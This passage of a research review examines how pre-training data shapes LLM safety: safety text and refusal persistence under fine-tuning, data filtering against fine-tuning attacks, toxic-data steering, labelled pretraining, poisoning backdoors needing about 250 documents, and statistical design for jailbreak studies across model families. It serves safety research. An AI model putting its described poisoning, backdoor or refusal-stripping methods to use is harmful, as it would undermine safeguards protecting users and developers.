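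After that fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The next stage, DPO on data that rewards helpful answers, made both refuse less. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests, excluding prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

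| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The difference also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Two models can therefore perform the same on a safety test but respond differently to further training unrelated to safety.

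The position of the safety text in training mattered as well as its content. In a separate test, two branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web pages, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first.

These results are consistent with the small effect of the recipe in Chang and colleagues' study. Filtered web pages and mathematics gave no more protection than ordinary web text, and the discussions of AI behaviour gave no consistent benefit. Only the machine-written educational text helped noticeably, mainly on XSTest. For refusals, one general corpus may be nearly as good as another, while text about harmful requests has a separate effect. However, the two studies measure different things, because Lu and colleagues counted refusals of plain requests and did not test jailbreaks.

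Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds, but this doesn't show how much a branch's results depend on the order of its last 500 million tokens. This matters most for the educational text, whose partial benefit could be due to chance. It is less of a concern for the safety text, which also helped in the test of order and in a different model family. On Pythia-1B, the refusal rate fell by an average of 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. However, the Pythia branches started from different refusal rates, so Lu and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence.

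The safety branch also refused more of the harmless requests than the web branch did, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

The effect shrinks quickly as the last stretch of text gets smaller relative to the earlier training. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points when they equalled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point advantage has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so it is compatible with no effect. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so 500 million would be less than 0.003% of its training, and a 1% share would take 180 billion.

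## Can pre-training data be chosen so as to make a model more robust?

The choice of pre-training data helps with some kinds of robustness. When developers remove text on a dangerous subject, the model lacks that knowledge, and attackers have trouble putting it back. When they add text that explains or refuses harmful requests, the model's refusals survive later training better. There is much less evidence that either change makes jailbreaks fail.

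These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on a test of one and badly on a test of another. Suppose someone asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily. The model may lack the information to answer. It may have the information but refuse, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. Or it may refuse now but answer after someone fine-tunes it, perhaps only on school mathematics. A model that lacks any information about virology may still attempt an answer, and one that resists every known jailbreak may stop refusing after a little fine-tuning.

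Comparing released models can't settle the question. In the survey of small models by Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 33% and 37% of the time against two versions of Phi-3 Mini, which Microsoft trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of carefully selected text, and 39% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B, which was trained on 9 trillion tokens. But Wang and colleagues point out that these models also differ in architecture and post-training. A better test is to change the corpus deliberately and keep nearly everything else fixed. Researchers can also make the change much larger than the differences between ordinary web corpora, which barely affect what jailbreaks work.

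### What *Deep Ignorance* removed

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering pre-training data can keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. Its proxy for this knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a fairly harmless public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic editing of viruses.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on these subjects. It keeps any document in the corpus that contains fewer than two of the terms, and about 92% of documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and discards only those that are actually about the unwanted subjects. Running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

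The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The strong filter removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This took out 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the specialist text used in the last stage of training. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the last-stage text, removing 4.96% of it. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

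These models have the same size and architecture as Pythia-6.9B, but they were trained mainly on DCLM instead of the Pile, and on nearly twice as many tokens. Like Pythia, they have had no instruction or safety training, so the experiment tests their knowledge, not whether they refuse requests.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two post-training defences. Circuit breaking trains small additional sets of weights to change how the model represents harmful text. If $v$ is the original internal representation of a harmful passage and $v'$ the new one, training pushes them towards

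$$v \cdot v' = 0,$$

so that they point in unrelated directions, while representations of harmless text stay as they were. The other defence combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, the training on shifted internal states that *MIXAT* also tested.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, whereas random guessing among the four answers would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one.

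### How well the ignorance lasted

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did better than the unfiltered model but not as well as the models with circuit breaking. Scores on unrelated subjects did not decline overall.

In attacks through the prompt, filtering held up better on average than circuit breaking against a version of GCG, but worse against a prompt that contained 16 solved questions.

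The filtered models' advantage was clearest when the researchers attacked by fine-tuning. They trained each model on the WMDP-Bio documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice changing only small sets of added weights. They report that earlier defences failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences did.

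Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. This suggests that filtering lasts longer because a filtered model has much less harmful knowledge to recover. Circuit breaking seems to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, so any training that disturbs the hiding can bring it back.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP documents and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much text an attacker would need to teach a model truly dangerous knowledge.

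The published error bars come from repeated attacks, so they don't include random variation in pre-training. That variation is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because the effect is large and appears in both the strongly and weakly filtered models.

### Where filtering did not help

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. This is a serious limitation of filtering when a model has a search tool, although a person with the same tool could often find the information without the model.

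Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering also made them more resistant to the prompt with solved questions. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Teaching the model falsehoods gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The researchers had another language model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

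The study covers one size and one architecture, so it can't show whether the result holds for LLaMA or Qwen2.5. In the closest replication that O'Brien and colleagues cite, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on other models' outputs, using filtered data, and reached a similar conclusion. Those models had at most 500 million parameters and were tested against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning. The effect will probably carry over to other architectures, because no network can recall facts that were not in its training data. However, a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

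### Safety text and the survival of refusals

Filtering works less well when the aim is to change behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then tried removing the harmful part, rewriting it and adding new material based on it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the resulting versions.

All the models then went through much the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. The researchers describe the models' rates of harmful answers at that point as near zero. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

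| Pre-training text | Harmful answers after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a rating of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus moderately harmful text rewritten with explanations and context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful passages | about 8% |

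Maini and colleagues conclude that removing harmful text alone increases risk, because the model never learns how to respond to it. Their evidence is a rise of five percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the study of 150 small chat models, average failure rates differed by a few points between pre-training runs on identical data. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is much less likely to be chance.

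The experiment adds one kind of text after another, so it doesn't show what each would do alone. If the model had not already seen the refusals, the explanatory articles might have helped less, or just as much.

The test of the tags has a better control, because developers can insert a special marker into harmful passages either during pre-training or only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the rate was about 8% with tags in pre-training and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning. The marker also lets developers discard continuations likely to lead to it when the model generates text. Some of the lowest rates in the study may therefore be partly due to how the model generates text as well as to what it has read.

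The paper seems inconsistent on two points. It says that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, which implies a starting rate of about 10%, not near zero. It also mentions a modest increase in needless refusals in one place but reports no such increase in another, where the test used 300 harmless requests.

Most importantly, these are largely plain requests, so the table measures how well refusals last, not how well they withstand jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini and colleagues' models. The versions trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning, and prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour worked on them.

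O'Brien and colleagues suggest why these results differ from their own. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from ordinary examples of helpfulness. This explanation fits the results so far, but none of the studies described here tested it by removing both kinds of text from one corpus and running the same attacks on the resulting models.

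### Adding toxic text

More surprisingly, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding harmful text to the pre-training data made a model easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. They raised the share of forum text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

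Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It can represent more concepts than it has dimensions only if some of them share directions. Write $v_i$ for the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of that concept as

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

which is the overlap with its closest neighbour. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves some other concept by 0.8 units, and the model may lose useful abilities. In a toy network with twelve concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became much less entangled as the researchers added more data about it.

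The larger models gave some support to this idea. Simple classifiers detected toxicity better from the internal states of the model trained with 25% forum text than from those of the model trained with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the network allowed especially good detection.

Without intervention, the models trained on more forum text produced more toxic output. Li and colleagues then steered the models during generation by shifting the internal states of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. With strong steering, toxicity fell and then rose as the share of forum text grew, so a moderate share worked best.

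Adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text also increased the total training data, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Some of the improvement might come from the 28% more training rather than from the toxicity. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text instead would be a useful control.

Wang and colleagues cite this study by Li and colleagues as controlled evidence that safety-related text in pre-training affects resistance to jailbreaks. That description is loose, because Li and colleagues varied toxic text and mainly tested how offensive the output was. The most direct evidence on jailbreaks here counts against filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that models pre-trained on filtered data, in this study and in *Safety Pretraining*, were sometimes less robust to certain prompt attacks than unfiltered ones after both had received safety training.

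The benefit also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can steer every response, but anyone who downloads the weights can switch the steering off, leaving a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Labels for good and bad text

The tags in *Safety Pretraining* extend an idea from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, in which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept undesirable text in the corpus but labelled it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, which came from the Pile in the toxicity experiments.

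An automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers placed a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. If $x_i$ is a sentence and $c_i$ its label, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(c_i, x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1}).$$

So the model learns from all the text, and it also learns which kind of text follows each label. To use the model, the researchers start with the "good" label and let it continue.

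The output of the model trained with labels had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Another test used an automated search for prompts that drew out toxic text, and the search grew more effective over several rounds. Labelled training also reduced undesirable output in this test, by up to a factor of ten. It gave more protection than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of labels, much as Maini and colleagues later found with tags.

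This study tested adversarial prompts on otherwise similar models, which most of the later studies did not do. But the models were tiny by current standards, were trained on about 1% as much text as Pythia, and never learned to refuse anything. Producing an insult when provoked is also a different failure from answering a dangerous request. The result makes it plausible that labels would help against jailbreaks, but confirming this would require a test on safety-trained models from several families.

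### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also tamper with pre-training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants text in the corpus so that the finished model misbehaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, where the model acts normally unless a particular trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary robustness tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the corpus. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave most sizes about 20 tokens per parameter. The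 backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Three training runs of each configuration gave similar results, so this finding is less likely to be due to chance than most of the findings about safety data.

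Souly and colleagues also checked the result on Pythia and on two chat models, but these checks test less than the main experiment does.

| Model | Stage of training | What varied besides the number of poisoned examples | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Full pre-training | Model size and amount of clean text | Gibberish |
| Pythia-6.9B | Short stretch of resumed pre-training | Share of poisoned text | Switch from English to German |
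| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | Clean examples, from 1,000 to 100,000 | Compliance with harmful requests |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | Amount of clean data | Compliance with harmful requests, or a switch of language |

In Pythia, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples that the model had seen, regardless of their share of the text. This agrees with the main result, but only one size of Pythia was tested, so it doesn't show that larger and smaller Pythia models need the same number. The results on Llama and GPT-3.5 concern fine-tuning, which uses far less data. The study includes no LLaMA, Mistral or Qwen2.5 model with poisoned pre-training. Still, the same pattern appeared in different models, training stages and behaviours, so it is unlikely to depend on one architecture.

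Safety text doesn't seem to have the same advantage. When Lu and colleagues added it at the end of pre-training, its benefit shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. This may be because a backdoor depends on a rare phrase, and ordinary text doesn't train the model to respond to it differently, whereas refusing harmful requests conflicts with what the model has learned about being helpful.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In Pythia, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened them, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. They cite one earlier study in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training, and another in which larger models kept backdoors better, though those backdoors did not come from pre-training. Their finding therefore shows how few documents can implant a backdoor, but not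 how many it would take for one to last into a released chat model.

It also gives a reason for caution about filtering. A filter that misses a fixed fraction of harmful documents will miss more of them as the corpus grows. Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens are about 33 times the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, so the same filter might let through about 33 times as many harmful documents. If learning dangerous facts, like learning backdoors, depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus, a filter that works at 550 billion tokens may be too weak at 18 trillion. Facts and backdoors may well differ, and training filtered models on corpora of several sizes would show whether they do.

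## How many families must a study test before its result can be called general?

The number depends on how much families differ and on what "general" means. In the worked example below, a study needs seven or eight families to detect a moderate average trend. To show that fewer than one family in twenty departs from the trend, it needs about sixty, and all of them must follow it. Testing more sizes of a single family can't replace testing more families, because one family gives no information about how much families differ.

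### Why more sizes can't replace more families

Suppose researchers attack several sizes of model in each of $k$ families and convert every success rate into log-odds. A simple description of the result for size $i$ in family $f$ is

$$y_{fi} = \alpha_f + \beta_f x_{fi} + \varepsilon_{fi},$$

where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, $\alpha_f$ is the family's general level and $\beta_f$ is its slope, the change for each tenfold increase in size. The slopes vary around an average with standard deviation $t$. The last term is the noise of one measurement, with standard deviation $s$, which includes luck in the choice of prompts and in the pre-training run.

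If every family has the same spread of sizes, the variance of the estimated average slope is

$$\frac{t^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{kS}, \qquad S = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

Adding sizes increases $S$, which shrinks the second term, but only adding families shrinks the first. With one family ($k = 1$) there is only one slope, so nobody can estimate $t$.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let $t = s = 0.3$, which means that noise would typically turn a true success rate of 50% into about 43% or 57%. Twenty sizes of one family, evenly spaced over three orders of magnitude, give $S = 16.6$ and a standard error of

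$$\sqrt{0.09 + \frac{0.09}{16.6}} \approx 0.31.$$

Five families of four sizes, each covering one and a half orders of magnitude, give $S = 1.25$ and

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.09/1.25}{5}} = 0.18.$$

Both designs test twenty models. The table adds some alternatives.

| Design | Models tested | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 10 sizes over 3 orders of magnitude | 10 | 0.32 |
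| 1 family, 20 sizes over 3 orders | 20 | 0.31 |
| 1 family, unlimited sizes | Unlimited | 0.30 |
| 2 families, 10 sizes each over 3 orders | 20 | 0.22 |
| 5 families, 4 sizes each over 1.5 orders | 20 | 0.18 |
| 10 families, 2 sizes each, 1.5 orders apart | 20 | 0.13 |

Researchers who tested only one family couldn't estimate the first term, so they wouldn't arrive at 0.31. They would calculate a standard error of about 0.07 from the scatter of their twenty points. That is right for the slope of the family they tested, but four times too small for the average slope across families.

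Testing ten families at two sizes each gives the lowest standard error in the table, but two sizes can't show whether robustness changes irregularly between them, as it does in Pythia's Spam results. Three or four sizes per family therefore seems a better compromise.

Real families may differ by more than 0.3. On the same log-odds scale, Yang and colleagues' success rates on the DBpedia topic task imply slopes of about −1.3 for T5 and −0.2 for OPT under the same attack. Two slopes are too few to estimate $t$, but they suggest the example is optimistic.

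### From an average to a general claim

Five slopes give a poor estimate of their spread, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. In the example, that is ±0.50. If the true average slope were −0.5, a study of five families would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Seven or eight families would raise that to about 80%.

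Even if we knew the average slope exactly, we could not be sure of the next family's slope. With an average slope of −0.5 and $t = 0.3$, larger models would be easier to attack than smaller ones in about one family in twenty.

Often the claim is the simpler one that a trend has the same direction in every family. If a share $q$ of all families follows the trend, the chance that $k$ families picked at random all follow it is $q^k$. Setting $q^k$ to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the lowest share that is still plausible when all $k$ tested families follow the trend.

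| Families tested, all following the trend | Lowest plausible share of families that follow it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 59 | 95% |

Wang and colleagues' survey of small models includes fifteen families. So if Pythia and one other family agree, that is almost no evidence about families in general, even if both results are certain.

These calculations also assume that the families are independent, but developers draw on the same web pages, copy each other's designs and train on text written by each other's models. If the slopes of any two families have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for five families rises from 0.18 to 0.26. Chat models built on the same base model are an extreme case, and they count as one family for a question about pre-training.

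A regression can account for family differences by giving each family its own level and slope. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different question, whether larger models lose less accuracy when a quiz question is in its original language instead of English. Without the family terms, the regression would treat three sizes of Qwen as independent evidence, and its intervals would be too narrow. A single pooled slope can also hide real effects. *DEPART* (2026) gives each of seven multilingual models its own slope for how finely its tokeniser splits a language. The pooled slope was near zero because slopes in opposite directions cancelled out. A pooled effect of model size on robustness could vanish in the same way.

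### What seven models can show

Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) shows how easily a small sample is misread. They tested seven models: three Llama models from different generations and one each from Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-4. They used plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak: role play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the rules, and obfuscation such as ciphers. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64 ($p = 0.12$), and they concluded that size does not significantly predict robustness.

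The correlation of −0.64 is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that size is irrelevant. It is a fairly strong tendency for larger models to be harder to attack. With seven models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be significant. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.94 to +0.25, so the data are consistent with anything from an almost perfect relation to a mild one in the opposite direction. The same correlation across ten models would have been just significant.

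The sample could hardly have settled the question. Five of the seven models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the trend depends largely on one model with 3 billion and one with 14 billion. $S$ is only 0.24, about a fifth of its value for a single four-size family in the example. Most of the models also come from different families, so differences in level ($\alpha_f$) add noise. These differences can be large even between generations of the same family. In an earlier version of the paper, attacks succeeded 18% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 48% against Llama 3.1 8B.

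The ranking also changes with the judge. Niloy and Rahaman's first judge counts any reply of at least 50 tokens as a success unless it contains one of 20 refusal phrases. A long, confused attempt to decode a cipher therefore counts as a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B is the most vulnerable model according to this judge, but Mistral 7B is the most vulnerable according to a second judge, which assesses the content of the reply. The second judge counted 62.3% of obfuscated prompts as successes, but gave only 7.1% its "harmful" label. It isn't reliable either, because it was given only the first 500 characters of each reply and the researchers have not yet validated it.

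One of their defences, having a model paraphrase each prompt before answering, first appeared to raise attack success on Mistral from 44% to 60%. But the 44% covered all five kinds of prompt, and the 60% only role play and obfuscation. With a matching baseline, the later version shows a rise from 10 successes to 12 in 20 prompts, which could easily be chance.

### When the judge is less accurate on some families

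*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that an automatic judge's errors differ between model families, which can distort rankings of their robustness. People labelled 6,642 responses from four models (Gemma 3 at 1 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. For plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time on the larger Gemma.

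These accuracies don't apply to everything a model writes. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out nearly all clear refusals. If a judge handles 800 clear refusals correctly and gets half of 200 doubtful responses right, its overall accuracy is 90%. But a reported success rate consists entirely of flagged responses, so errors among them matter a great deal. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round.)

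The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. If two families both have a reported rate of 60%, but the judge's precision is 90% for one and 50% for the other, the corrected rates are 54% and 30%. In the paper's example, an attack called Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. Best-of-N tries many slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

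Taking a vote among several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. It seems safer to have people label a sample from each family without knowing which model wrote each response. The sample should include some unflagged responses, since the precision correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Other conditions to hold equal or report

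Lucky guesses are easy to overturn, so researchers comparing classifiers could attack only the inputs that every model in the study classifies correctly. These inputs would be mostly easy, but they would be the same for each family. For chat models, the equivalent is to run the same requests with and without the attack and report both rates.

The attack must also be neither too weak nor too strong to reveal differences between families. If it fails on all of 50 prompts, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, so two families with rates of 0.5% and 5% might both score zero. Differences also disappear when success rates are close to 100%. Howe and colleagues chose the number of rounds separately for each task to avoid this. If families differ greatly in robustness, there may be no single setting that works for all of them, so it is better to report success at several attack budgets.

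The attack budget can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of model does. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds independently with a probability of 0.1% against one model and 1% against another. After 727 attempts, the number in a study described below, the attacker has succeeded at least once on 52% of requests against the first model and 99.9% against the second. Errors by the judge also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a model that never gives a harmful answer will also have a measured attack success rate of 52% after 727 attempts. For comparisons between families, the number of attempts or rounds is usually a better unit for the attack budget than a fraction of pre-training compute.

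Papers often omit the system prompts they used, though these are easy to report. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, a system prompt with a safety reminder cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough because the test used only 20 prompts per model and the phrase-matching judge, but the effect is larger than most differences between families. A study can compare products by keeping each developer's default system prompt, or compare the models themselves by removing all system prompts. Either comparison can be useful if the study makes clear which it did.

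Chance in pre-training is harder to control. It accounted for about a third of the variation in average failure rates among Chang and colleagues' small chat models. It is part of $s$ in the formula above, and testing more prompts doesn't reduce it. Researchers can average over several runs for Pythia and the *DataDecide* models. They have only one run per released model for LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so they should allow for a larger $s$ than they would estimate from their prompts alone.

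### How MLCommons chooses models

Researchers usually pick models because they are familiar or convenient, which makes it hard to know what population a result describes. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed rule in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They started with the open-weight chat models available from the hosting service Together AI, then excluded models below 1 billion parameters, repackaged copies and closely related models from the same company. They split the rest at 31 billion parameters and ranked each group by downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the previous month. They then took the top models from each list, with at most one per company, aiming for five per group.

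The study lost two of its ten chosen models when Together AI changed its catalogue, leaving three smaller models (from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba) and five larger ones (from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax). None is a Llama or Mistral model.

The rule prevents researchers from choosing models that suit their conclusion, and others can repeat the selection. But it produces a list of popular models, not a random sample of families, so the results describe the models many people download. The rule also allows only one model per company in each size group, which makes it unsuitable for measuring slopes across model sizes. Only Google appears in both size groups, and its two models are from different generations.

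Every model in the benchmark received each of 264 harmful requests, both plainly and in disguised forms. Disguising the requests raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, or 7.57 percentage points. The increase averaged about 21 points for the smaller models, which implies an average of roughly zero for the larger ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary. It could reflect the models' size, but also the companies behind them, since most companies appear in only one size group.

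The difference is also sensitive to single models. The benchmark counts Gemma 4 31B as large, though it is right at the boundary. Because it gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one, moving it to the smaller group would lower that group's average gap from about 21 points to below 16. Maple and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have inflated the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three smaller models, by using it to choose the most effective attack settings and to generate the prompts for one attack.

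The overall average also depends on which models are in the panel. If both missing models had belonged to the smaller group and had its average gap, the overall gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

The benchmark's scores can't easily be corrected for its judge's errors. On responses labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe responses at that rate across the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9%, but the average score under attack is half that. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's responses as a whole.

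Maple and colleagues describe this release as a design study, a first run that estimates how much each part of the procedure adds to the variation in results. For example, they found that the human labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, so the next version will need labels for responses from more models. The same approach would suit studies of model size. Researchers could run a pilot with a few families to get a rough estimate of $t$ and $s$, then work out how many more families they need.

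### Can cheap tests make large samples affordable?

Strong attacks take so much computation that few groups can run them on many families. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether tests that need less computation could predict the results. They attacked 33 open models with six methods, including GCG, BEAST and PAIR, and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 727 attempts worked. They compared these results with three quick tests: sending the harmful question as is, starting the model's reply with an agreeable opening, and shifting the vectors that represent the prompt.

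Across six families, asking directly ranked the models in almost the same order as the full set of attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two tests had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. On an H100 graphics processor, the full set takes 1,731 seconds per request, while asking directly takes about one second. Testing twenty models on 300 requests each would take almost 2,900 hours with the full set and less than two hours by asking directly.

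Direct questions can rank models but don't measure how much they differ, because all but the weakest models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. This makes direct questions a poor basis for estimating slopes. Ranking models well with them also takes at least 50 prompts, and more as models become more robust. Shifting the vectors takes about five seconds per request and tracks the actual success rates more closely.

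Many of the 33 models share a base model, so they provide fewer than 33 independent cases. Of the 24 that Beyer and colleagues list by name, six derive from Mistral 7B and four from Llama 3, with only one each from Qwen and Gemma. Most of the other nine are versions of Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned. The high correlation may largely reflect whether a model had much safety training.

The pattern could also fail to hold for newer models. In Deniz and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.5 resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o but scored lower on general safety tests. A sensible compromise would be to run the test that needs fewer resources on every available family and the full attacks on a smaller selection. The full attacks would show whether the first test still works for those selected families.

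### When one family is enough

A single counterexample can refute a universal claim. On the WordLength task, GCG attacks succeed about as often against large Pythia models as against small ones, so larger models aren't always harder to attack, regardless of the results for Qwen2.5.

One well-controlled family is also better for finding causes. Chang and colleagues could attribute differences in jailbreaks to chance in pre-training because their models shared everything else. In a sample of eight popular models, variation in corpus, architecture and safety training would have hidden those differences. Adding more such models would make the average more precise but would not separate these influences, because developers tend to change them together.

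Control also makes small effects easier to see. In the worked example, the standard error of a family's slope is 0.07 when the study tests twenty sizes of one family, and 0.27 when it tests four sizes from each of five families.

The most informative design repeats one controlled experiment within several families. *MIXAT* comes close for adversarial training. It compares versions of the same model, for each of six chat models, so differences in the families' starting robustness matter less. But the six models come from only three families, and by the calculation above, a method that wins in all three could plausibly win in as few as 37% of families overall.
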